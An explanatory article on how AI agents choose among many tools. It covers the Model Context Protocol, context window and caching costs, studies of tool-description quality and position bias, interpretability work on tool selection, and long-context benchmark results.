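# How AI agents choose among large numbers of tools: tool search, long context windows and reliability

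## What is a tool call, and why do agents now have so many tools?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. On each pass, the model calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. A tool is any operation that the program can carry out for the model, such as sending an email, querying a database or opening a file. A developer who builds an agent for one job may give it five or ten tools. An agent that works across a whole company's software may have hundreds or thousands, written by many suppliers, and it has to find the right one before it can do a task. Developers can give the model every tool's description at once or let it look tools up as it needs them, and both approaches work to a degree but fail in different ways.

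### One call, step by step

A language model produces text. It cannot check the weather or send an email itself, but it can write out, in a fixed format, a request for another program to do so. That program is the host: the application that runs the model, supplies it with descriptions of the tools and carries out its calls. There is a small example in Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, a page of developer documentation from the company that makes the Claude models. A user asks about the weather in San Francisco, and the host passes the question to the model together with a tool definition much like this one:

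```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Look up the current weather in one place.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "City and country, e.g. Lima, Peru"
      }
    },
    "required": ["location"]
  }
}
```

The definition consists of a name, a description in ordinary language, and a parameter schema, which lists the inputs the tool accepts and their types. The tool here has one required input, a piece of text for the location. The model does not see the program behind the tool. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) point out in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* that models choose tools from this kind of metadata instead, so if a tool was not in the model's training data, the definition is the only information the model has about it.

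The model now returns a structured block instead of an answer. The block contains the name `get_weather` and the argument "San Francisco, CA", and the model then stops. The host runs the lookup and sends a second request, which repeats the first and adds the model's call and its result, 15 degrees Celsius and partly cloudy. The model uses the result to write a sentence for the user. In a longer task, it might make another call instead, and the loop would continue until it had no more calls to make.

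The model writes both the tool's name and its arguments, so it can get either wrong. Anthropic warns that if a user asks only "What's the weather?", a model may fill in New York as the location without asking. Anthropic's Opus models are much more likely than its Sonnet models to notice that the location is missing and ask for it.

The second request in the example repeats the tool definitions because the model keeps nothing from one request to the next. The host has to resend the definitions and the conversation so far every time, and all of it has to fit into the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, roughly three quarters of an English word. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, tool definitions count toward the context window, along with the developer's instructions, the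 messages, the tool results and the model's reply. The company's recent models have windows of one million tokens, while its older ones have 200,000.

### Where the list of tools comes from

Without a common standard, developers have to write separate code for each pairing of an application with a service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, removes most of this work. A company that wants agents to use its service writes an MCP server, a program that offers one or more tools in the standard format, and any host application that supports MCP can connect to it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host runs a separate client, a small connecting component, for each server. A server cannot read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host has the full conversation and combines the tools from all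 its servers into one catalogue.

To get the list, the client sends each server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its definitions, in several pages if there are many. When the model picks a tool, the client sends that server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments. Names have to be unique only within a single server, so two servers may well offer different tools under the same name, such as `search`. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers these messages, therefore recommends that hosts put a server identifier in front of each name.

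The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not specify what the host does with the list of tools it receives. The simplest approach, used in the official MCP tutorial for client developers, is to fetch the list and send the tool descriptions to the model with the user's query. This is adequate for a few small servers.

Until the summer of 2026, a server could help keep the list of tools short by changing it during a session with a client. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that ended this arrangement, gives the example of a database server that first offers `connect_database` and adds `query` and `list_tables` only after the model has called it. The protocol revision of July 28, 2026 abolished sessions. Every request now stands alone, and a server may no longer vary its list between connections or change it as a side effect of a call. Under the proposal,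 the database server must offer all three tools from the start. `query` takes a connection identifier as an argument and returns an error if the model calls it too early.

The rules changed because hosts had never agreed on what a session was and could not safely reuse a tool list fetched in an earlier one. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one open from launch until the user quit. A host that started many subagents (helper agents that each take on part of a job) had to fetch every server's list again for each subagent. Under the new rules, the host can fetch each server's list once for all its subagents, and the server attaches a time limit to the list, which is five minutes in the specification's example.

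A host that wants to show its model fewer tools now has to do more of the selection itself. Servers may still return different lists to different credentials, so a host that connects with narrower permissions may receive a shorter list. But a user's permissions usually cover far more than the task requires. Any finer selection has to happen after the list leaves the server, either in the host or in a gateway between the two. GitHub uses a gateway in its own agentic workflows to hold a list of approved tools and hide the rest from the agent, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that oversees MCP. A host can also keep tool definitions out of the context window until the model searches for them, which is called deferred loading.

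Hosts probably lost little by the change. Alexander describes the common case as a tool list that never changes after the developer builds the server. He also reports an automated survey of 1,000 open-source servers, which found that 90 percent made no use of the session identifier in their application code. The survey did not count servers that altered their lists midway, so their exact number is unknown. Servers that depend on sessions can also stay on the older version of the protocol until their developers rewrite them.

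### Why there are so many

Most MCP servers are thin layers over existing web APIs, the interfaces that let other programs request operations such as "create an issue" or "list recent messages". Software companies have long published these APIs, and turning one of their operations into a tool takes little effort. *From REST to MCP* (Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues, 2026) examined 116 official servers whose vendors had a public web API. It traced each tool's code to the first outside service the tool contacted, and found that 88.6 percent of the servers relied on the vendor's API for some or all of their tools.

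The same study suggests that catalogues could grow much larger. GitHub's API has more than 600 operations, and its MCP server offered 51 tools when the researchers counted. Slack, the workplace messaging service, has over 200 operations, and its server offered eight tools. Across the 42 servers whose APIs had a machine-readable description, the median server exposed 19 percent of the available operations. Developers keep the number down by choosing what to leave out, but automatic conversion can bypass that choice. FastMCP, a popular framework for building servers, can turn every operation into a separate tool, and some users have reported that the resulting descriptions overflowed the context window. When Mastouri and colleagues generated servers automatically from 80 API descriptions, 76 percent of the tools they sampled worked at the first attempt, and automated repair of the descriptions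 raised that to 94.2 percent.

The best recent figure for the size of the whole ecosystem comes from *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), which counted 21,643 servers in the entire public MCP registry, downloaded in August 2026. The protocol's maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of their main software kits in their July release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), but this is not a count of users because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. Li and colleagues worked with records of 367,174 tools from five registries, a figure that overstates the number of distinct tools because the same tool can appear in several registries.

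Many of the tools that remain after duplicates are removed are still very similar. In a cleaned set of 288 tools for sending email, Li and colleagues found 169 named `send_email`, with 78 different sets of parameters among them. No agent connects to the whole ecosystem, but a company that adds a server for each service it uses will soon have a large catalogue, and may have several tools that do nearly the same job.

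### What the definitions cost

Anthropic's late-2025 post *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the best-known figures on this, for a setup with five servers. The last column, tokens per tool, is calculated from the other two.

| Server | Purpose | Tools | Tokens (approx.) | Tokens per tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | code hosting | 35 | 26,000 | 740 |
| Slack | workplace messaging | 11 | 21,000 | 1,900 |
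| Sentry | error tracking | 5 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Grafana | monitoring dashboards | 5 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Splunk | log search | 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| **Total** | | **58** | **55,000** | **950** |

The definitions of these 58 tools take up about 55,000 tokens before the user has typed anything. The number of tools is a poor guide to how many tokens they use, since Slack's 11 definitions are nearly as long in total as GitHub's 35. A server for Jira, a project tracker, would add another 17,000 tokens, and in one of its own setups Anthropic saw definitions reach 134,000 tokens.

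The five servers take up more than a quarter of a 200,000-token window, and the internal setup takes up two thirds. In a one-million-token window, those shares fall to 5.5 and 13 percent, which is tolerable. Larger windows have only postponed the space problem, because at 950 tokens per tool, a catalogue of 1,000 tools would take up about 950,000 tokens and leave room for almost nothing else. Accuracy is a separate problem, since it can fall as the window fills up, long before space runs out.

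### Prompt caching

Resending 55,000 tokens with every request would be expensive at full price, but prompt caching avoids most of that charge. When a model processes text, it computes intermediate values that the provider can keep in memory for a while. If the next request begins with exactly the same text, the provider reuses those values and the model processes only what is new. Tool definitions suit caching well because they come at the beginning of the request and seldom change during a conversation.

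According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, one of the company's current models, cost $8 at the ordinary rate, $10 when the provider writes them to the cache and $0.20 when it reads them back. Suppose an agent with the five servers above makes twenty requests during a task. The definitions alone would cost $8.80 without caching and about $0.76 with it, including $0.55 for the first request.

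The saving applies only if the cache entry hasn't expired, which by default happens after five minutes without use, and the stored text exactly matches the new text. Changing the name, description or parameters of a single tool invalidates the whole cache, including the conversation that follows the definitions. So a host that swapped tools in and out at the top of the request during a task would keep paying to have everything processed again. This is also why the MCP specification recommends that servers return their tools in the same order every time. Deferred loading avoids the problem. Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching* explains that a definition the model finds by searching is added to the conversation at the point where the model found it, which leaves the earlier text unchanged.

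Caching cuts the price of the tool definitions to a fortieth, but the cached tokens still occupy the context window, and the model responds as it would without the cache. An agent that confuses two similar tools will therefore still confuse them when their definitions are cached.

### Two measures

Researchers who study large tool catalogues have to measure both whether a search finds the right tools and whether an agent reliably finishes its tasks. Recall at k is the share of the tools needed for a task that appear among the first k search results. If a task needs two tools and only one is in the top five, recall at 5 is 50 percent. Pass^k is the share of tasks that an agent solves in every one of k independent attempts. If an agent has a 90 percent chance of solving each task on each attempt, its expected pass^8 is about 43 percent.

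## How does a model pick one tool from the list in front of it?

A language model chooses a tool by writing its name token by token, as it would write any other word, and has no separate component for the choice. It takes in the tool definitions and the user's request as one long text. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, so the choice depends on how probable each name is after that text. The program behind the tool doesn't affect the choice, because the model receives only the definition.

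### How accurate the definitions are

MCP has no built-in way to check a tool's definition against its code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool described as a weather lookup. The code looks up the weather, but it also saves the city in the user's history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. A model that picks this tool for a weather question has no way to detect these other actions.

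To find out how common such mismatches are, Shi and colleagues built a checker that uses a language model to compare each tool's description with its code. The checker prompts the model twice, once to judge whether the two agree and once to judge whether they conflict, because the wording of the question can bias the answer. A further step resolves any disagreement between the two answers. Across 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers, the checker flagged 9.93 percent. Overclaiming was especially common. A typical case would be a description that says a tool searches local and cloud files when the code searches only local ones. A small share of the servers accounted for most of the faulty tools.

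Many other descriptions are unhelpful without being false. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,831 servers collected in March 2025. The most common defect was a tool name that other tools also used, with 7,894 cases. There were also 3,449 wrong explanations of a parameter and 3,093 descriptions that left out what the tool returns. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 856 tools on 103 servers and found at least one quality problem in 97.1 percent of the descriptions. That is ten times the rate from the code comparison, but a quality problem can be as minor as a missing explanation.

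These defects change which tool a model picks. Wang and colleagues took ten groups of five real servers that did the same job, and rewrote the description of one server in each group. GPT-4o mini, a small and old model, then chose the rewritten server 72 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected by chance. It chose that server most often for vague requests such as "Read file", at 78 percent, and less often for detailed ones, at 68 percent. In a separate test of each kind of improvement, clearly stating what the tool does and when to use it had the largest effect, raising the selection rate from 6.2 to 17.8 percent. Cutting unnecessary words raised it only from 9.1 to 10.6 percent. The rewritten description always competed with four unimproved ones, so its advantage would probably shrink if every developer wrote good descriptions.

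### Changing one part at a time

Real tools tend to differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell which difference led a model to choose one. Li and colleagues therefore built artificial tools that differed in only one part of the definition. They tested GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus on five tasks: sending an email, getting the weather, creating an issue on GitHub, placing an order and opening a pull request (a proposal to merge code changes). In each trial the model received one request and two, three or five tools, all of which could do the job. The researchers rotated the order of the tools and recorded which one the model called.

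The models ran with thinking, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, switched off, or set to minimal for Gemini. The results therefore describe quick choices, and a model that reasons about its options first might choose differently.

Each part of the definition had two versions, and the table shows those used for the email task. The last column counts the estimated effects that were statistically significant across all tasks and models when the list had three tools.

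| Part changed | Common or fuller version | Alternative | Clear effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter schema | `to`, `subject`, `body` | `recipient_id`, `subject`, `message` | 23 of 28 |
| Description | purpose, parameters and return value | purpose only | 21 of 30 |
| Server name | `email-server` | `message-server` | 19 of 29 |
| Tool name | `send_email` | `send_gmail` | 6 of 29 |

The estimates come from a conditional logit model, a standard statistical model of how people or programs choose among options. It gives each tool a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

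```
score       = β (if the tool has the common or fuller version)
              + γ (for the tool's place in the list)

probability = e^score ÷ the sum of e^score over all tools in the list
```

The coefficient β measures the effect of the wording, and γ separately measures the effect of the position. Among the clear effects, the median size of β was 3.82 for parameter schemas and 1.48 for server names. If one tool out of three had the common version and position made no difference, the model would pick that tool 96 percent of the time with a β of 3.82, 69 percent with 1.48, and 33 percent with zero.

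Schemas matter most, which is surprising because their main purpose is to tell the model how to call a tool it has already chosen. In a follow-up test on the email task, Li and colleagues renamed the parameter `to` as `recipient_id` in one of two otherwise equal tools, and the models picked the renamed tool in only 1 to 10 percent of trials. When the new name was `receiver` instead, they picked it in 35 to 51 percent. The word "receiver" appeared in none of the requests, so the models were not just matching words. The most likely explanation is that `recipient_id` suggests an internal ID number, which the user hasn't supplied, while `receiver` could well be an email address. The renamed tool's disadvantage largely disappeared when both tools had the same short description of each field, so a developer could fix the problem with one line of text.

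The models also tended to pick tools whose inputs were separate fields. For creating an issue, they chose a tool with four separate fields over one with a single catch-all `params_dict` in 93 to 100 percent of trials. The catch-all did not list what belonged inside it, so the model had less information about the inputs. For pull requests, the models chose between a tool with separate `owner` and `repo` fields and one with a single `repository` field. The preference for separate fields weakened in all five models when the user wrote the repository as one path, such as `cedar-labs/web-dashboard`, and reversed in Qwen. The models seem to compare the form of the request with the form of the schema before they choose.

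Fuller descriptions also made tools more likely to be chosen, but mostly when few tools had them. In the email task, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek were more likely to choose a tool with a fuller description when the other two tools had brief ones. When two of the three tools had fuller descriptions, these gave no advantage with GPT and DeepSeek, and Gemini leaned towards the tool with the brief description.

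The coefficients compare particular edits, so a different pair of server names or schemas would have given different numbers, as `receiver` and `recipient_id` show. Still, the ranking held up fairly well when the researchers let two email tools differ in all four parts at once. Parameter names had the largest coefficient in every model except Qwen, one of the five, where the description's was somewhat larger. Each trial ended when the model chose a tool, without running it.

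### The order of the list

When tools differed only in name, models usually chose the first one in the list. With two tools for placing an order, all five models in the study by Li and colleagues chose the first in 92 to 100 percent of trials. With three tools for creating an issue, every model except Gemini chose the first in 79 to 96 percent of the trials that varied the tool name, compared with 33 percent expected by chance.

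Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested the same tendency with pairs of identical listings. GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini each chose the first-listed tool about 86 percent of the time and the second about 14 percent. In an earlier exploratory experiment with several other models, DeepSeek-V3 also favored the first tool, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it only 21 percent of the time. Yet when Li and colleagues varied only a name or a description, the same Claude model always picked the first of the two order-placing tools. Neither experiment explains why Claude's results differ. Position bias probably depends on details of the prompt as well as on the model, so a host developer can't assume that models will always favor the top of the list.

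The bias also makes it risky to compare tools or models using a single list order. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) therefore ran each query five times in *BiasBusters*, moving the tools around the list between runs. Deployed agents generally don't vary the order. A host that keeps its tool definitions in a fixed order so they can be cached also gives the same tool the same advantage on every request. If two tools are interchangeable, this doesn't harm the user's task, but it can determine which company receives the request and its data.

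Order matters much less when the definitions give the model a reason to prefer one tool. For GPT-5.4 nano, Wang found that the gap fell from 72 points to 47 when the two listings were equivalent but not identical, and to zero when only one tool covered the region or language that the task needed.

### When one of the tools is wrong

A preference between two equally good tools does the user little harm. To see whether a real requirement would override it, Li and colleagues offered the models two email tools, identical except that one had an optional `cc` field. With an ordinary request, the models mostly chose whichever tool came first. When the user asked to copy someone in, all five models chose the tool with the `cc` field in every valid trial, even when it came second.

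A misleading parameter name could undo this. When the tool with the `cc` field also used `recipient_id` instead of `to`, three of the models chose it in only 53 to 67 percent of trials, even though the user had explicitly asked for a copy to be sent and the other tool had no field for it.

The smallest model, GPT-5.4 nano, also had trouble with numerical limits. In Wang's experiments, neither nano nor GPT-5.4 mini ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language. But when the tools differed in a numerical limit, nano picked one whose limit was too low in 16 percent of trials. Most of these errors came from file management, where the user had a 300 MB file and the tools had limits of 5 MB and 2 GB. Nano chose the 5 MB tool half the time. It made no mistakes with an email to 120 people when the limits were 3 and 500 recipients, possibly because that comparison needs no unit conversion.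 Wang made this breakdown after seeing the data, and it covers only a few applications. Mini never picked a tool with too low a limit when the descriptions were plain. Sales language made both models worse, and tool authors can use it deliberately, which is a security problem.

*Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) tested a wider range of traps. Agents had 12 working tools from five servers, plus look-alikes that were each unsuitable in one particular way, such as returning old data or requiring an input the agent could not supply. The agents worked through 120 tasks, three times each. Averaged across tasks, the share of calls that went to a look-alike ranged from 1 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 38 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Newer versions have since replaced several of the larger models in the test, so the figures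 describe an earlier generation.

| Model | Calls to look-alikes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.0% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.4% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.1% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.8% | 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.1% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.1% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.8% | 23% |

The two small models were misled by almost every kind of look-alike tool. The six larger ones called look-alikes that were out of date, had missing inputs or were too narrow for the task in less than 3 percent of the tasks that contained them. They called look-alikes described as more powerful in 22 percent of tasks. When asked to convert 5 miles to kilometres, for example, GPT-4.1 chose a "research-grade" tool named `advanced_convert_units` over `convert_units`. It is debatable whether this is a mistake in the same sense, because although the plain tool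 was enough, nothing in a description like that suggests the advanced one would fail.

The larger models also called tools that needed a login in 9 percent of the tasks where the description didn't mention the login. Reading the description more carefully would hardly have helped, so the agent had to recover after it got the error message. When Opus 4.8 called a look-alike tool, it went on to call a correct one in 82 percent of tasks, though there were only 11 such tasks. Llama did so in 18 percent. Across all the models, Anand and Chattaraj found that agents completed about half the tasks when they recovered and about one in six when they didn't.

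### What happens inside the model

A model may choose the wrong tool because it overlooked the right one. Researchers can test this by looking at the model's internal computation. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation, and revises it in a series of steps called layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention assigns weights to the earlier tokens, and information from the tokens with high weights flows into the position the model is working on. Researchers can add up the weights on each tool definition to see which one the model is drawing on most. After the last layer, a step called the readout turns the accumulated information into a score for each possible next token.

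Chen (2026), in *Looking Is Not Picking*, measured attention in three open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard benchmark for tool calls, and offered about five tools each on average. The models chose wrongly in 198 of 900 attempts. In 80 percent of these failures, the correct tool received the most attention, compared with the 21 percent expected by chance. It received less attention than the chosen tool in only 10 percent. So in most failures, the model was drawing on the right definition but still produced the wrong name.

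Chen then tried to repair the failures, either by changing the prompt or by intervening in the computation.

| Repair | Failures repaired | Correct choices spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Put the correct tool first | 18% | 5% |
| List the correct tool twice | 17% | 4% |
| Raise the output score of the correct name | 59% | 0% |
| Increase attention to the correct definition | 91% | 3% |
| Shift the activations towards the correct tool | 91% | 2% |

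Changing the prompt repaired at most 23 percent of failures, while the interventions in the model's computation repaired 59 to 91 percent. Chen concludes that the fault lies in the readout, which in this study includes the late layers leading up to the final scores. Adding attention to the correct tool helped in the last quarter of the layers but did harm in the first half.

The contrast in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because every repair in it requires someone to know the right answer, and a strong enough push towards the right name will fix a wrong choice whatever caused it. A further test is more convincing because it needed no knowledge of the answer. Whenever a model was unsure between its top candidates, Chen replaced its choice with whichever of the top three had received the most attention. This raised accuracy from 78 to 90 percent, so the attention weights must have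 contained useful information that the models' choices did not reflect.

At least two thirds of the 198 failures came from the way Chen ran the test and would not have occurred in ordinary use. Chen computed the probability of each tool's name and took the highest, instead of letting the models write their calls freely. When the same models wrote freely, they named the right tool about 93 percent of the time, which leaves roughly 64 errors in 900 attempts. Arguments were a bigger problem than names. Only 63 percent of the freely written calls had both the right name and the right arguments, and extra attention to the correct definition did not improve the arguments overall. The method of following attention also failed in longer interactions, where it lowered accuracy by 27 points in a scripted series of airline customer-service tasks.

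Other evidence suggests that the choice starts to form before the readout. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model began its answer. They averaged this activation over two or three requests for the same tool to get a "tool vector". They could predict which tool a new request needed by finding the tool vector closest to its activation.

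They could also change which tool a model picked. To switch it from a weather tool to a calendar tool, for example, they would subtract the weather vector from the calendar vector and add the difference to the activation. On a list of 15 tools, this made eight open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters write the target tool's name in 56 to 78 percent of the 210 possible switches. Without the change, the models did so at most 1 percent of the time, and random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

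Such a change could work only by raising the score of the target's name, which would reveal little about how the model chooses. Wu and colleagues checked this in three of the models by removing the part of the change that raised the score. The switches then almost entirely stopped in the last layer, but 92 to 100 percent of them still worked in the middle layers, so the activations there carry some part of the choice before the model scores any names. Chen's extra attention worked best in the last quarter of the layers, so the two experiments give different locations for the choice, although they used different interventions and mostly different models.

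It is less clear what the tool vectors represent. A separate program that was given only the user's request predicted the right tool about as well, so the vectors may reflect the topic of the request as much as any decision by the model. Tool names also limited how far the vectors could control the model's choice. A change in the last layer affects only the first token the model writes, so it could not switch a request from `get_weather` to `get_news`, which both start with `get`. When the list grew to 150 tools, the success rate in three models fell to between 20 and 25 percent, and most of the failures began with the right word but ended in another tool's name.

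Both teams needed access to the models' internals, so they worked with fairly small open models, mostly with lists of 20 tools or fewer. Neither study includes comparable measurements of the leading commercial models, whose developers keep the internals private.

Such measurements could help catch a wrong call before the host carries it out. Wrong calls were more common when a request lay almost equally close to two tool vectors. This warning sign scored 0.74 to 0.79 in three models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but most of that came from a quirk of the benchmark. Nearly all the errors fell in tool lists where at least two tools had example requests, and within those lists the score dropped to between 0.51 and 0.63. Wu and colleagues also used the tool vectors to override the model's choice on 20 live airline tasks. The success rate changed by −30 to +5 percentage points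 across five models, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

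## What happens when every tool is loaded into a very long context window?

The largest context windows now hold about a million tokens, enough for roughly a thousand tool definitions. Loading the whole catalogue guarantees reachability, meaning that the model can see every tool a task needs. But it also risks distraction, the loss of accuracy that irrelevant tools cause even when the right ones are in view. The size of that loss depends on the model, how similar the tools are, and what else is in the window.

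### How much fits, and at what price

Claude Fable 5.2 has a context window of one million tokens, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a profile by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the current GPT-6.2 Astra, has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. That includes up to 128,000 tokens of output, so the input can be at most 922,000. If tool definitions were as long as the average in Anthropic's five-server setup, a developer could load just under 500 tools and leave half of the input space for the task.

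Some developers charge more per token for long inputs. The lowest rates for GPT-6 Astra on Amazon's cloud service are $10 per million input tokens for windows of up to 272,000 tokens and $20 for the full window, according to AWS's price list, *GPT-6 Astra*. Google's surcharge for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a predecessor of Gemini 4, began at 200,000 tokens, as Rosa Del Mar (2026) noted in March. Anthropic dropped its surcharge for two models that same month. According to its *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*, a request of 900,000 tokens costs the same per token as one of 9,000. Anthropic's product page for its newest model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, also gives a single input price.

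Caching lowers these costs, but a very large catalogue remains expensive. Suppose an agent includes 900,000 tokens of definitions in each of a task's twenty requests. The definitions alone would cost about $12 on Fable 5.2 and about $57 on GPT-6 Astra, even if every request after the first read them from the cache. On the same assumptions, the five-server catalogue would cost $0.76.

### Why a model can accept a long input and use it badly

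The size of the window shows how much text a model can process. How well the model uses that text is a separate matter, because all of it competes for attention. In each attention step, the weights on the earlier tokens add up to one. If one token is relevant and n others are not, and the relevant token's score is higher than theirs by s, its share of the weight is:

```
weight on the relevant token = e^s ÷ (e^s + n)
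```

With a score advantage of 12, the relevant token gets 94 percent of the attention weight among 10,000 other tokens, 58 percent among 120,000 and 14 percent among a million. A model can compensate by separating relevant from irrelevant text more sharply, and the advantage it needs grows slowly as the number of other tokens increases. To keep half the weight, the relevant token needs an advantage of 9.2 among 10,000 others and 13.8 among a million.

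Similar items are a bigger problem. In the same example, a second token with the same score as the right one takes as much weight as 163,000 irrelevant tokens. Real models combine many such steps, so these figures only illustrate the tendency. Errors can also have causes other than attention. In Chen's experiments, the correct tool usually received the most attention even when the model chose another.

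The position of the information matters too. *LongFuncEval* (Kate, Pedapati and colleagues, 2025), an IBM Research study, reviews tests from 2023 and 2024 in which models often missed a fact in the middle of a long text. It attributes part of the difficulty with long inputs to rotary position embedding, a common method of encoding each token's position. This method tends to weaken the link between tokens that are far apart, which favors text near the end of the input. Tool definitions come at the beginning of a request, so during a long task they end up further from where the model is writing than almost anything else.

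### What the long-context tests show

In the earliest tests, the model had to find one odd sentence hidden in a long document. Developers now use harder tests, such as multi-needle retrieval. In this test, the user makes nearly the same request several times in a long conversation, for example asking for a poem about the same animal, and the model has to reproduce one particular answer, say the third poem. This resembles choosing among similar tools, although tools usually differ in more than their order.

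Another test, GraphWalks, fills the input with a list of links between nodes with meaningless names. In the "parents" version, the model must find every node that links directly to a given node. In the breadth-first search version, it must follow links outward for several steps, so an early mistake carries into the later steps. The F1 score combines the share of correct nodes the model found with the share of its answers that were correct, and a perfect score is 100.

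Agentpedia, a website about AI tools, took the following scores from the system card that Anthropic (2026) published in June. A system card is a report on a model's abilities and risks. Claude Mythos 5 is the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards.

| Model | Breadth-first search, 256,000 tokens | Breadth-first search, 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 |

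On the longer input, Mythos 5 lost 12 points of accuracy and Opus 4.8 lost 18. But Mythos 5 still scored 97.5 on the parents version at a million tokens, so finding items scattered through a very long input was much easier for it than following a chain of them. Picking a single tool is more like finding scattered items, which suggests that a leading model could work with a thousand definitions. GraphWalks is easier than picking a tool in one respect, though, because the question contains the exact name the model has to look for, whereas a user who wants to send an email rarely knows the tool's name.

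Newer models do not always score higher on such tests. Claude Opus 4.7 improved on Opus 4.6 in software engineering but got worse at multi-needle retrieval, according to All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a summary of Anthropic's report. A developer who upgrades for general ability may therefore get a model that handles a long tool list less well.

The long-context section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, has only one test, ProgramBench. The agent receives a compiled program and its documentation and has to write new source code that behaves the same way. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6 percent of the hidden tests, against 86.3 percent for Fable 5 and 85.4 percent for Opus 5. The runs reached up to a million tokens, so the result is evidence that these agents can do demanding work in long contexts. But each score is an average over runs of all lengths,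 so it can't show whether accuracy fell as the window filled up.

### More tools, longer results and longer conversations

General tests of long inputs don't show how well a model handles long lists of tools. Kate and colleagues tested this directly in 2025, along with two other ways an agent's context grows. They took 858 questions from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard and added randomly chosen tools from the same benchmark until the list reached a set length. The shortest lists had 8,192 tokens and 49 tools on average, and the longest had 120,000 tokens and 741 tools. They also moved the correct tool to different places in the list. They counted a call as correct if its name and arguments matched the answer key, without running the tool.

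The table gives results for one of the three question sets. In the first two columns, the correct tool was a tenth of the way down the list. The last column shows how much the score varied when the researchers moved the correct tool.

| Model | Highest score at any length | Lowest score at any length | Range across positions with 741 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 83% | 74–83% |
| QwQ-32B | 91% | 45% | 14–45% |
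| ToolACE-8B | 92% | 28% | 28–71% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 22% | 19–32% |
| BitAgent-8B | 92% | 12% | 12–57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 9% | 9–17% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 81% | 9% | 8–18% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 92% | 2% | 2–40% |

A ninth model, Mistral-large, fell from 94 percent to zero. GPT-4o, the only closed model in the study, held up far better than the rest. On a second set of questions, its score with 741 tools ranged from 65 to 81 percent depending on the position of the correct tool, and its lowest score, 60 percent, came from a shorter list. The length of the list affected GPT-4o's score less than the tool's position did. ToolACE, BitAgent and Llama 3.1 70B tended to do better when the correct tool came late in a long list, while Granite did worst when the correct tool was in the middle.

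The study's abstract gives the range of these losses as 7 to 85 percent, and other papers, including the one by Mastouri and colleagues, have repeated it. The scores are a better guide than this range, because it leaves out Mistral-large and because the study's percentages are not ordinary relative losses. For example, the study reports a fall from 0.94 to zero as 94 percent rather than 100 percent.

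Many failures were more basic than choosing the wrong tool. The weaker models often stopped writing calls in the required format. Given 741 tools and asked for the area of a triangle, Mistral-large explained the formula and worked out the answer itself instead of calling a tool. Asked for the greatest common divisor of 12 and 15, it wrote more than 3,000 tokens of repeated subtractions. Models that did better with long lists usually kept to the format and made their mistakes in the tool's name or arguments.

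The tool definitions in *LongFuncEval* were also unusually short, so even its longest lists used far fewer tokens than a large catalogue of real MCP tools would. With 741 tools in 120,000 tokens, each definition took up about 160 tokens, a sixth of the average in Anthropic's five-server setup. At Anthropic's average, 741 tools would need about 700,000 tokens.

The second condition left out the tools and varied the length of a single tool result. The researchers wrote 566 questions about responses from a travel-booking service, such as the cleanliness rating of one rental car or the cheapest price among all of them. As the response grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 69 to 64 percent, Llama 3.1 70B's from 74 to 35 and Mistral-large's from 72 to 6. Even the best models got more than a quarter of the questions wrong at the shortest length. Questions that required filtering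 or combining several records were harder than those asking for a single value.

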